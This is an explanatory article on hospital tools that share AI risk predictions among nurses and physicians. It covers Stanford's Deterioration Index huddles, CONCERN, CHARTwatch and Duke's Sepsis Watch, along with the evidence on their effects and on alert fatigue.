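# Shared hospital tools for combining AI outputs with clinicians' judgment, and why they are rare

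## What a shared coordination tool is and how AI outputs usually reach clinicians

Many hospitals run prediction models on their patients' records. A model may estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection), need intensive care or return soon after discharge. The hospital's software then turns the estimate into a warning on a screen or phone. Software that gives clinicians warnings, predictions or advice about a specific patient is called clinical decision support. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) points out that most health AI supports individual users. But a care team of nurses, physicians, therapists, pharmacists and others usually looks after each hospital patient.

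A shared coordination tool shows the same AI output to several members of a clinical team, prescribes a step for them to take together, and records their judgments and the decision. This is a working definition, because there seems to be no standard definition or name for such tools.

### The path of an ordinary alert

The Deterioration Index is a good prediction to follow from start to finish. It estimates the risk that a patient will worsen enough to lead to an emergency call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Epic Systems, the American company that makes the index, sells electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which hospitals keep patient data, orders, notes and alerts. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024).

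*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes how predictions of deterioration reach clinicians at Stanford Hospital in California. Every 15 minutes, software collects the latest values of 31 physiological measures from each patient's record. A logistic regression, which is a formula that weights each measure and adds up the results, turns them into a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians see nothing until the score passes Stanford's threshold of 65. Then a flag appears beside the patient's name in the EHR's patient list, and a banner appears when someone opens the chart. The first time a patient's score passes the threshold, the software also sends a phone alert.

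The clinicians who helped with the design mostly preferred not to see a score for every patient. The designers also hid the score because they thought the model was too weak to support fine distinctions among high-risk patients. In their test, its area under the curve was 0.70, meaning that a patient who deteriorated had the higher score in about 70% of pairs with a patient who did not (chance would give 50%). The banner therefore shows the same risk for all high-risk patients, a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or a rapid response team within the next 6 to 18 hours. A rapid response team is a group of critical-care staff who come to a ward patient who is getting worse.

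In the first stage of the rollout that Holdsworth and colleagues planned, all three signals went only to physicians. The plan added nurses in a later stage. Stanford's physicians spend most of the day moving between units and read the EHR on mobile devices, while a nurse stays on one unit near the same patients. In the first stage, the nurse would hear of the warning if the physician got in touch. Holdsworth and colleagues argue that designs of this kind assume a "linear causal chain" from the alert to the recipient's actions, and leave out how doctors and nurses talk to each other and whether they have the same idea of the risk.

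Other hospitals use other formats. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed deployed models and found five patterns: pop-ups that block the screen until the user responds, passive displays, ranked worklists, links to a set of recommended orders, and messages to a team. Pop-ups were the most common. Under the usual design rule for decision support, the "Five Rights", the right information should reach the right person in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. The rule refers to a single person, who need not be a physician. For example, COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses.

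Newer systems are often still designed for a single user. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a program that lets a clinician explore a patient's risk over time and check which measurements drive it. The 16 clinicians in the study reported less mental effort and more confidence, while their diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same. The program shows the model's reasoning to the clinician using it, which is a different problem from getting a second clinician to look at that reasoning.

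### What a flag is worth

Two rates determine how much attention a flag deserves. Precision is the share of flagged patients who later have the predicted event. Recall is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged beforehand. The table uses 1,000 invented patients, 25 of whom deteriorate. That is close to the rate in Stanford's test, where 152 of 6,232 hospital stays (2.4%) included an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a rapid response call.

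| Threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged, then deteriorated | Flagged, stayed well | Deteriorated without a flag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 22 | 30% | 12% |
| 65 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 15 | 10% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who deteriorate but also produces many more false alarms. Which row is best depends on how harmful a missed patient is compared with a false alarm.

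The middle row has the precision and recall that Stanford measured at its own threshold, 20% each. A flagged patient therefore has a 20% chance of deteriorating, compared with 2.5% for a patient picked at random from the table, so a visit prompted by a flag is much more likely to be useful. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that most clinicians in a Stanford focus group said they would want such an alert. The same clinicians accepted that four out of five deteriorating patients would never be flagged, so the model can't replace ordinary monitoring.

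An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation. A high override rate can be a sign of carelessness or of a useless alert, as people often assume, but the rate alone is not enough to tell. Suppose staff on each of two wards dismiss 15 of the 25 flags in the middle row, so both wards have an override rate of 60%. All 15 patients stay well on one ward, but 3 of the 15 deteriorate on the other.

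Doctors' reasons for real overrides are just as mixed. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 firings of a blood-pressure alert in primary care, of which doctors overrode 59.6%. The most common reasons they selected were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient, none of which rejects the advice. Some wrote that the decision belonged to another physician. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. It also describes the danger that, after enough false alarms, clinicians will override alerts out of habit, including the true ones.

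That habit is part of what clinicians mean by alert fatigue, a term without a settled definition. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some no longer noticed alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or layout and clicked it away ("it's like whack-a-mole"), and some found it tiring to work out what an alert required them to do. A few alerts had still prompted a useful thought even though doctors dismissed them within seconds. This is one reason Newton and colleagues want researchers to ask clinicians about fatigue as well as count overrides.

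The number of alerts matters, though. When two Duke University hospitals put an early warning score into their electronic health record, the system produced 175,357 alerts in a year, sometimes more than 100 a day for one patient. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses ignored 86% of them and that the rate of intensive-care transfer or death did not measurably change.

### What counts as a shared tool

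The working definition of a shared coordination tool closely follows three features that Li and colleagues list for two systems at Stanford: the same information for physicians and non-physicians, a structured workflow, and a documentation tool in which team members can read each other's entries.

A shared coordination tool must show the AI output to several roles, so an ordinary alert to one person does not qualify. If a physician receives a warning and then phones the nurse, the nurse hears the physician's reading of it and may never learn that the software produced a warning. The tool must also include a joint step, which rules out a warning that is only sent to several inboxes. The shared record must hold the clinicians' judgments as well as the outcome, so that a nurse's worry remains on file when the physician decides to wait.

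A messaging app is not a shared coordination tool in this sense, even if the whole team uses it. Stanford's clinicians text each other about patients in an app called Voalte, which also delivers the deterioration alert to their phones. Without the alert, they could still use the app to talk, but it would give them no AI output to discuss. A committee that approves software doesn't qualify either. Its members may review a model's error rates and vote on whether the hospital should use it, but they don't make decisions about individual patients' care.

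Real arrangements often satisfy the definition only in part. The main forms are these:

- In a joint huddle, such as the one that follows a deterioration flag at Stanford, a nurse and a physician both receive the flag and hold a short structured talk about the patient.
- A go-between reviews the output first and then contacts the treating clinicians, as nurses do in Duke's Sepsis Watch programme and, according to *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*, in a critical-care team at Yale New Haven Hospital.
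- For scans, software can alert a whole treatment team at once, and arbitration by a further reader or a panel can settle a disagreement between readers or between a reader and the software.
- In a case conference, specialists meet to discuss a patient with an AI output in front of them or with material that an AI system prepared.

### Why involve the team, and why not

The argument for team tools starts from the fact that no single team member knows everything relevant. According to the trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), nurses often notice subtle changes in a patient before the vital signs shift, and they respond by watching the patient more closely and writing more in the record. Physicians covering several units often don't have time to read those notes, so nurses and physicians can end up with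 different understandings of the same patient's condition.

An alert sent to one person can also misfire because two people share the work it concerns. In a small example from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), pharmacists and physicians share the job of checking which medicines a new patient takes at home. An alert about the unverified list fires at physicians who open the process before the pharmacist has finished.

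Disagreement about a patient's risk can also go unvoiced. In interviews before the Stanford pilots, Li and colleagues found that non-physicians who saw the risk differently often did not feel able to act on their view. They responded by making the flag itself the reason for a conversation, whether or not anyone believed the prediction. In their account, the model serves as a "dispassionate mediator", which it can do with modest accuracy. Stanford Medicine (2024) similarly describes the model as "accurate enough to warrant a conversation".

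This is the designers' case for their own system, and it doesn't establish how much the AI contributes. Children's hospitals have used huddles without AI. *Optimising paediatric afferent component early warning systems* describes one programme that combined scheduled huddles with a "watchstander", a senior nurse or doctor whose main duty was to know which patients were at high risk. Transfers to intensive care that reviewers traced to unrecognised deterioration fell by nearly half. If most of the benefit comes from the discussion, a prediction is useful mainly for choosing which patients to discuss. Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, expect better coordination when several clinicians can consult the same recommendation, but this is a viewpoint article and they acknowledge the lack of data.

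One reason to make a single clinician responsible is speed, since each added recipient means another interruption. In the middle row of the table, sending each flag to both a nurse and a physician causes 50 interruptions, 40 of them about patients who stay well. A conversation also takes longer than a glance at a chart.

A well-tuned alert to one person can also have a large effect. COMPOSER produced about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and Amusa and colleagues report that in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after its introduction. The study compared 705 days before with 145 days after, so other changes at the hospitals could account for some of the fall. Still, the result suggests that a prediction can be useful without a meeting.

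Accountability is the more serious worry. Singh, Thomas and colleagues, in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), tracked 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans at an American veterans' clinic, none of which involved AI. If someone other than the patient's regular primary care provider had ordered the scan, the system alerted both. Alerts with two recipients had about twice the odds both of going unread and of lacking timely follow-up. The researchers suspected that each recipient assumed the other was dealing with the alert, and seven of the clinicians they telephoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible.

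The comparison was not randomised, and scans ordered by a stand-in may be easier to overlook for other reasons. But the explanation is plausible, and it is a strong argument against simply copying an AI alert to more people, though a weaker one against a tool that makes the recipients talk and names who will act. In the same data, alerts that a radiologist followed up in conversation had far lower odds of being neglected (odds ratio 0.12), although radiologists probably called only about emergencies.

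Whether it is enough to alert one person depends on the decision. A prescriber who receives a warning about a drug dose can usually correct it alone, and a huddle would only delay the correction. When a patient is deteriorating, the nurse may have made the key observation while the physician has the authority to order the transfer. The decision needs both of them, so alerting only one is not enough.

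## One risk flag for nurse and physician, followed by a joint discussion

In January 2021, Stanford Hospital began a pilot on some wards that sent the same alert to both the nurse and the physician when a patient's score on the Deterioration Index reached 65. The hospital expected them to discuss the patient and fill in a shared form. Li and colleagues describe the design and the first year of use, and Gallo and colleagues later estimated the effect on patients.

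### From the alert to the shared form

At first the alert showed little more than the prediction. The designers worried that busy staff would misread or ignore it, so they revised it early in the pilot. The new text included the patient's name, the risk and instructions to contact the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, and the patient's main medical team.

Under the protocol by Holdsworth and colleagues, whoever receives the alert first checks whether it fits the patient. When nurses also receive it, they check this themselves before contacting the physician. The software helps by showing how much each of the 31 measures contributed to the score. If the prediction looks badly wrong, a clinician can look for an incorrect or outdated value behind it, such as a mistyped breathing rate.

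The huddle follows a format that hospitals call SBAR, for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The situation is always that a patient is at high risk of getting worse. The nurse then describes any nursing concerns, and the physicians suggest the likely reason for the deterioration. For the recommendation, the form lists optional responses, including new orders, a move to a higher level of care, a consultation with the intensive-care team, a family meeting and a talk about the patient's goals.

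The protocol's checklist also covers the patient's airway, intravenous access and wishes about resuscitation. The last item is an agreement on what to do if the patient keeps getting worse, so the nurse knows when to call again.

The nurse and physician record all this in a checklist that opens from the alert in the EHR. A report in the patient's chart then shows what each contributed, so a colleague on the next shift can read both views.

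### Why a weak model might still be useful

Li and colleagues claim that the model gives the team a common reference point, even when some members disagree with the prediction. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient has become slightly confused, but the physician saw him an hour ago and thought he was stable. Without the flag, the nurse would have to start the conversation by questioning the physician's judgment. Because the flag triggers a joint discussion, the nurse's observation comes up as a routine item on the form. They may then form a similar idea of how likely the patient is to get worse and why, which Li and colleagues call a shared mental model of risk.

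This can work even when the physician already knows of the risk. Physicians often complained that they already knew what the model predicted, and the designers largely accepted this. But the designers noticed that physicians who knew of the risk had often not taken the steps that should follow from it. On this view, the flag is useful mainly as a prompt to act.

The flag's accuracy still matters. At the rate of deterioration in Stanford's test, staff who picked patients at random would need about 40 huddles for each patient who deteriorated. With the flag's precision of 20%, they need five. A less accurate flag would waste more of their time and probably use up their patience. Because the flag's recall is low, most deteriorating patients would get no huddle from this system, however well the huddles went.

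So it matters whether another score would choose patients better. Stanford picked the Epic index because it was fairly easy to connect to the hospital's software and met most of the project's requirements. In the local test, the area under the curve was 0.71 according to Li and colleagues and 0.70 according to the protocol, both lower than the figure Epic reported. Epic had included events in the first six hours after a prediction, which Stanford left out because a warning that late gives the team too little time to respond.

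In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared the Epic index with five other scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and which a nurse can calculate without a computer. NEWS had an area under the curve of 0.829, compared with 0.808 for the Epic index. To compare the scores' alerts, the researchers chose thresholds for the Epic index that matched two common NEWS thresholds as closely as possible, first on recall and then on the share of harmless readings that stay below the threshold.

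| Alert level | Score and threshold | Precision | Recall | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | NEWS, 5 | 9.5% | 51.5% | 31 hours |
| Moderate risk | Epic index, 41 | 6.3% | 50.7% | 31 hours |
| High risk | NEWS, 7 | 19.1% | 31.5% | 8 hours |
| High risk | Epic index, 54 | 14.5% | 24.2% | 1 hour |

Precision and recall in this table refer to single readings of the score, and the warning time refers to whole hospital stays. Edelson and colleagues counted the warning time as zero when a patient deteriorated without ever reaching the threshold, which happened in 46% of the relevant stays for the Epic index at a threshold of 54. The one-hour median therefore reflects missed patients as well as late alerts.

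The 0.808 can't be compared directly with Stanford's 0.71, because the event at Yale was a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, including the first six. NEWS outperformed the Epic index at Yale, and that comparison is fair because both were tested on the same patients and events.

Machine learning can still do well at this task. The machine-learning model eCART had the best score by a clear margin, with an area of 0.895. The paper's affiliations include a company, AgileMD, as well as universities, so a replication without commercial ties would be useful. The NEWS result is more awkward for Stanford's design, because the argument about alignment doesn't require machine learning, and a simple sum of points might start the same conversations with fewer false alarms.

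### What nurses and physicians did with the flag

In the first year, Li and colleagues counted 3,022 hospital stays on two pilot wards, and 313 of them had at least one flag. The project aimed for a documented huddle in only half of the flagged stays, because most flagged patients would not deteriorate and staff might reasonably decide that some didn't need the full procedure.

The pilot sustained that target overall, though completion varied from month to month. Completion rose in the seventh month, after an upgrade made the form easier to fill in. The true number of huddles was probably higher than recorded, since staff didn't document all of them correctly.

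A nurse contributed to every completed huddle, but this is weak evidence of teamwork because nurses were also the ones who filled in the forms. A form filled in by a nurse will contain a nurse's entry whether or not a real discussion took place. Physicians documented very little, so a later reader can't tell whether the nurse and physician agreed.

Surveys fill part of the gap. Thirty of the 52 nurses on the first ward responded, and nearly all thought the workflow added value to patient care. About 90% said it changed how they looked after patients. Charge nurses adjusted which patients each nurse had, or how many, and bedside nurses visited flagged patients more often or examined them more thoroughly. The project team had been circulating stories of patients the flag had helped, which may have made the answers more favourable.

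Nineteen residents (physicians in specialist training) also answered a survey, and 17 of them had cared for at least one flagged patient. Half said they respond to an alert by calling, messaging or visiting the nurse. The other half said they take no action themselves, although 64% reported that the nurse had contacted them after an alert. So some conversations evidently took place without a physician making an entry in the record.

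The most common obstacle was that physicians had just assessed the patient and saw no point in doing more, which 30% of them reported. Another 14% named workload and 14% named disagreement with the model, which in a survey this small means two or three people each. Physicians seem to have ignored the flag more often because of its timing than because they disagreed with it.

### Fewer escalations near the threshold

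Process figures can't establish whether patients benefited. Gallo and colleagues studied that with a regression discontinuity design, which estimates the effect of a treatment that people receive only above some cutoff. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably about as sick as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. If the rate of emergencies rises smoothly with the score and then drops suddenly at 65, the likely cause is the alert and the staff's response to it.

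The researchers used each patient's highest score during the stay, ignoring scores after an emergency. They fitted one line to patients scoring below 65 and another to those scoring above it, giving more weight to patients close to the cutoff. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at 65.

Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 adults stayed on one of the four wards that had the system by then. The main analysis used the 963 whose highest score lay within 7 points of the threshold. The paper also gives a figure of 953, because its table of patient characteristics leaves out 10 patients with missing information on age and other illnesses.

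The main outcome was an escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimated effects at the threshold were:

| Outcome | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
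| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

For every 100 patients at the threshold, about 10 fewer had an escalation, but the true number could be anywhere from about 1 to 20. The study did not detect an effect on deaths, and was unlikely to detect one unless it was very large, since the interval runs from about six fewer deaths per 100 patients to nearly six more.

Several checks support the main result. Patients just above and just below the threshold were similar in age, in other illnesses and in when in their stay their scores peaked. Scores didn't bunch on one side of 65. Gallo and colleagues also ran the analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores no clinician saw, either because the system hadn't started on their ward or because their ward wasn't part of the pilot. Among them there was no drop at 65; the estimate was a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1.

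The result depends on how many patients the analysis includes. The researchers tried every width from 1 to 15 points on either side of 65. All the estimates favoured the intervention, but beyond 9 points the intervals included zero. Adding patients usually narrows an interval, so the estimate presumably shrank, possibly because a straight line fits badly over a wide range of scores. When the researchers fitted curves instead, using about 10 points on either side, they got a reduction of 14.3 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 26.0. A sceptic could fairly say that a finding this close to zero shouldn't depend on such choices.

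The drop in escalations is also hard to interpret. Staff may have treated patients earlier and prevented emergencies. But the form offers a consultation with the intensive-care team, and arranging one in a huddle might replace a rapid response call without improving the patient's condition. A clear fall in deaths would resolve this uncertainty, but the study was too small to show one.

The finding also applies only to patients with scores near 65. At much higher scores, the team may already have recognised the danger, which would make the alert redundant.

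Above all, Gallo and colleagues tested the intervention only as a whole. When a patient was above the threshold, the patient was flagged, and the nurse and physician were alerted and told to hold a huddle. None of this happened for patients below it. The improvement could have come from the conversation, or equally from nurses visiting flagged patients more often, which requires no agreement with a physician. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also starts from the premise that effectiveness may depend on the whole chain from detection to response and not only on the algorithm.

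The staged rollout that Holdsworth and colleagues planned could separate some of these effects, because nurses would join the physicians one ward at a time. Comparing the two stages would show what nurses' involvement adds, but not how much of that comes from the nurse's alert and how much from the nurse-led huddle.

The claim that a weak model can align a team is plausible but unproven. The evidence from Li and colleagues so far consists of interviews, surveys and completed forms, though they list the quality of communication among the outcomes they intended to study later. To test the claim directly, researchers could ask the nurse and the physician separately for their estimates of the risk, before and after the huddle, and see whether the estimates moved closer together. They could also compare flagged patients whose teams hold a huddle with flagged patients whose teams only see the flag.

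Evaluations of similar designs seem to be scarce. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, searched for nursing-related studies that met a fairly strict standard for causal evidence. They found ten evaluations of working machine-learning systems, published up to June 2026. In their descriptions, only Stanford's workflow includes a huddle between nurse and physician.

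### Advance care planning with a shared form and no meeting

Stanford applied the same ideas to advance care planning, a less urgent task in which clinicians ask seriously ill patients about their values and goals so that later treatment can reflect them. These conversations are uncommon in hospital, and Li and colleagues wanted more of them.

Every 24 hours, a model estimates each patient's risk of dying within 12 months. The designers set the threshold to flag the quarter of general medicine patients at highest predicted risk. In a test on 5,965 patients, 60% of those flagged died within a year. That is three times the precision of the deterioration flag, though death within a year is much easier to predict than an emergency within 18 hours.

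Clicking the flag opens the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a set of questions from Ariadne Labs with wording tested on patients. Its sections form one document in the EHR, which physicians and other team members can read and edit. The physician discusses the prognosis, and an occupational therapist might ask which abilities matter most to the patient near the end of life.

The first design included a huddle before the conversation. Staff said they were short of time, and the matter was rarely urgent, so the designers dropped the huddle. Any trained team member can now start a section within their professional role and then message the others. Stanford kept the meeting for patients who might be in danger within hours, and uses a flag and a shared document to coordinate the slower work.

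Between July 2020 and January 2022, the model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. The pilot sustained its target of a documented conversation for 10% of the flagged stays, or about 14 a month. Someone other than a physician contributed to 42% of the completed conversations. This is better evidence of shared work than the 100% figure for nurses in the deterioration huddles, because physicians could have completed the conversation forms alone.

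Occupational therapists had wanted to take part in such conversations before but typically hadn't. They said they could often add something about what patients hoped to be able to do. The results don't show whether the conversations changed patients' later care. Li and colleagues planned to look at outcomes such as hospice referrals and readmissions, but they reported only on the completed conversations and what staff thought of them.

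### CHARTwatch in Toronto

CHARTwatch is a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate at Unity Health Toronto, a Canadian hospital network. According to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, the network developed it after a study of its own physicians' predictions. The physicians were right less than a third of the time about which patients would die in hospital or need intensive care. This finding also made clinicians more willing to accept help from software.

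Verma and colleagues carried out the evaluation on general medicine wards, and Kosmidis and colleagues summarise it. An alert from the model starts a care pathway for high-risk patients. Charge nurses and bedside nurses use the risk information to decide how closely to monitor patients and how to assign nurses to them. Stanford's charge nurses reported doing much the same, but on their own initiative.

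Verma and colleagues studied 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after the launch, weighting them to make the patients in the two periods comparable. The risk of dying in hospital while not receiving palliative care was 26% lower after the launch.

This kind of comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital, so the researchers also looked at 8,470 admissions to specialist medical wards that had no alerts, and checked whether deaths fell further on the wards with CHARTwatch. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.24). The estimate barely changed, which is mildly reassuring, but the interval allows for anything from half as many deaths to about a quarter more. CHARTwatch may well save lives, but the controlled comparison can't confirm it.

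### CONCERN: a score from nurses' own worries

The models at Stanford and Toronto estimate a patient's risk and pass the estimate to the staff. CONCERN relies mainly on the staff's own behavior, using the timing, frequency and content of entries in the record to detect the extra checks and notes that nurses make when they are worried. Those nurses may have noticed that a patient is a little paler and needs slightly more oxygen, or that blood pressure recovers more slowly after they turn the patient in bed.

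A nurse could once show colleagues such a worry by putting a coloured sheet at the front of a paper chart or circling a value in red. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that electronic records have no equally visible substitute.

CONCERN is meant to supply one. Every hour, it turns the patterns into a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name, and every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team can see it. Double-clicking the icon opens the details behind the prediction. Sarah Rossetti, who led the project, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system makes nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

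The icon does not come with a huddle or a shared form, and hospitals in the trial kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. CONCERN therefore meets only the first part of the working definition of a shared coordination tool, which is that staff in several roles see the same output.

Its evidence is stronger than Stanford's in one important way, because it comes from a randomised trial. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive-care units at four American hospitals to show the icon or continue as usual. The original protocol described a weaker, non-randomised design. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays over a year at each site, and the final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

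The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). NEJM Journal Watch puts the risk at 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Patients also went home more than half a day sooner on average, according to AMIA, an American association for medical informatics. The size of this effect is uncertain in the preprint, because its summary gives an 11.2% shorter stay but its reported ratio of 0.914 implies about 9%.

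Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9% with CONCERN, whereas they appeared to fall at Stanford. Earlier recognition could explain the rise, if physicians moved patients who would otherwise have stayed on the ward until it was too late. A hospital that judged the systems by transfers alone would conclude that Stanford's worked and CONCERN did not, even though only CONCERN has a randomised trial with fewer deaths.

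The rise in transfers also complicates the death count. In the preprint's main analysis, Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first bad event, which could be death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. They counted 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it. A patient who had an unplanned transfer and then died in intensive care would count as a transfer, not a death. Since transfers were more common with the icon, the count may leave out some deaths in that group.

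The percentages in NEJM Journal Watch match the same counts, so they don't resolve the question. A fall in deaths without an earlier recognised emergency would still be an achievement, because those are the deaths an early warning should prevent, but it would be a narrower result than a 35.6% fall in all hospital deaths.

The trial also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any of the measured events. If a red icon led a team to discuss a patient's wishes, and the patient then chose such an order and died, the analysis would not count that death. This might not have happened often, but it would make the icon look more effective than it was.

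The model may also behave differently once nurses can see its icon. Rossetti and colleagues trained it on records from 2015 to 2019, when nurses charted without one. A red icon might now lead a nurse to check the patient more often and write more. The model could count this as further concern, so its score would partly reflect its own earlier warning.

CONCERN is still the best evidence so far that showing one score to a whole team can help patients, and it didn't prescribe a conversation about the score. The trial didn't compare the icon alone with the icon plus a huddle, so it doesn't show that Stanford's huddle is unnecessary. It also didn't compare an icon for the whole team with one that only physicians could see. Nurses and prescribers said that CONCERN made them more aware of their patients' condition, but some of the benefit may have come from a single physician who saw a red icon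 on a patient list and went to the bedside.

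## Nurses and remote teams who pass the model's warnings to the bedside

Stanford's flag and the CONCERN icon go directly to the clinicians treating the patient. Other hospitals send a model's warnings first to a go-between, usually a nurse, who can drop those that make no sense and add context to the rest. But the physician then depends on that person to recognise an important warning and pass it on in time.

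The best-documented example is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched in its emergency department in November 2018. Duke had previously sent deterioration alerts to ward nurses, who ignored most of them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital then built Sepsis Watch around a small group of rapid response nurses.

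### From a coloured card to treatment

Every five minutes, software collects new data on the department's patients and checks them against Duke's criteria for sepsis. Every hour, a neural network estimates how likely each patient is to meet those criteria within the next four hours. An app shows each patient as a coloured card, which is black if the patient already meets the criteria and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk.

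A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the cards on a tablet, alongside other duties. When a black or red card appears, the nurse opens the patient's chart and looks at the reason for the visit, medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that one nurse said the emergency staff's own notes were the most useful part of the chart.

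The nurse then phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. The physician can decide to treat the patient for sepsis, keep watching or rule sepsis out. The nurse moves the patient's card to the matching list in the app, but it goes on the treatment list only if the physician agrees.

Treatment follows a bundle, a set of steps with deadlines. Within three hours, staff should take blood cultures to look for bacteria, measure lactate (a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen) and give antibiotics. Further steps are due within six hours. Duke's leaders had found that staff often completed some of these steps but missed the later ones, so the nurse's job continues after the call. The app shows which steps staff have ordered and completed, and the nurse phones the department about any that are missing. Finally, the nurse writes a note in the EHR for the physician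 who admits the patient to a ward.

At first, the rapid response nurse called a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the patient's nurse about outstanding treatments. Duke soon had the rapid response nurse call the patient's nurse directly.

Sepsis Watch only partly meets the working definition of a shared coordination tool. It has a joint step, the phone call, and it records the nurse's assessment and the physician's decision. But the nurse is the main user of the app, so the physician usually hears about the model's output rather than seeing it.

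The neural network also accounts for only some of the calls. Before the launch, Duke counted about 14 patients a day who met the sepsis criteria and about 7 at high risk. Ordinary rules identify the first group, and only the second needs a prediction. If few patients were in both groups, about two-thirds of the calls could have been made without machine learning.

### Phone calls about a score without reasons

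In early 2019, Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight rapid response nurses about the new system. Four of the 15 had helped to develop it, which may have made the answers more favorable. The nurses thought the model was accurate and much better than the early warning score they had used before, but the physicians trusted it less.

Duke had chosen a model that doesn't explain its scores. Clinical leaders cared more about accuracy, and they argued that sepsis has many causes but largely the same treatment. That argument is reasonable for choosing a treatment, but the physician on the phone first had to decide whether the patient had sepsis.

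When physicians asked why a patient who didn't look septic had a red card, the nurses couldn't say, because they saw only the colour and the patient's data. Nurses were also uncomfortable calling about a patient with little in the chart, and some waited for more results so they would have something to say.

Waiting can use up most of the advantage of an early warning. Among patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department before the launch, half met the criteria within 1.9 hours of arriving, and a quarter within 50 minutes. A nurse who waits two hours for test results will be too late to predict sepsis in half of these patients. One nurse said it could also take an hour or two to reach a physician who was busy with an emergency.

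Some physicians complained, conversely, that the calls told them nothing new. One said that whenever he or she ordered blood cultures, a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour later. This is plausible, because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect an infection. Like CONCERN, the model partly measures what clinicians already think. The same physician admitted considering infection in such cases but not being worried enough to start the full bundle, so a call might still change the treatment.

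Physicians reported both missed cases and false alarms. One remembered at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call, as well as false alarms about patients who turned out to have a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Several asked for feedback on cases that the model had caught and they had missed. Duke's preliminary research found that individual cases persuaded frontline clinicians, while managers responded more to statistics.

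The physicians doubted that they were the ones who most needed help, since they think about sepsis all the time. They expected the system to be more useful to doctors in training, or at smaller hospitals with a poor record on sepsis. Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019.

### Hierarchy and repair work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for two years and published their findings in 2020 as *Repairing Innovation*. Its publisher, the New York research institute Data & Society, describes the study's central idea as repair work. A new system disrupts how people in a workplace share information and exercise authority, and repair work is what they do to restore those relationships, or build new ones, so that the system can function.

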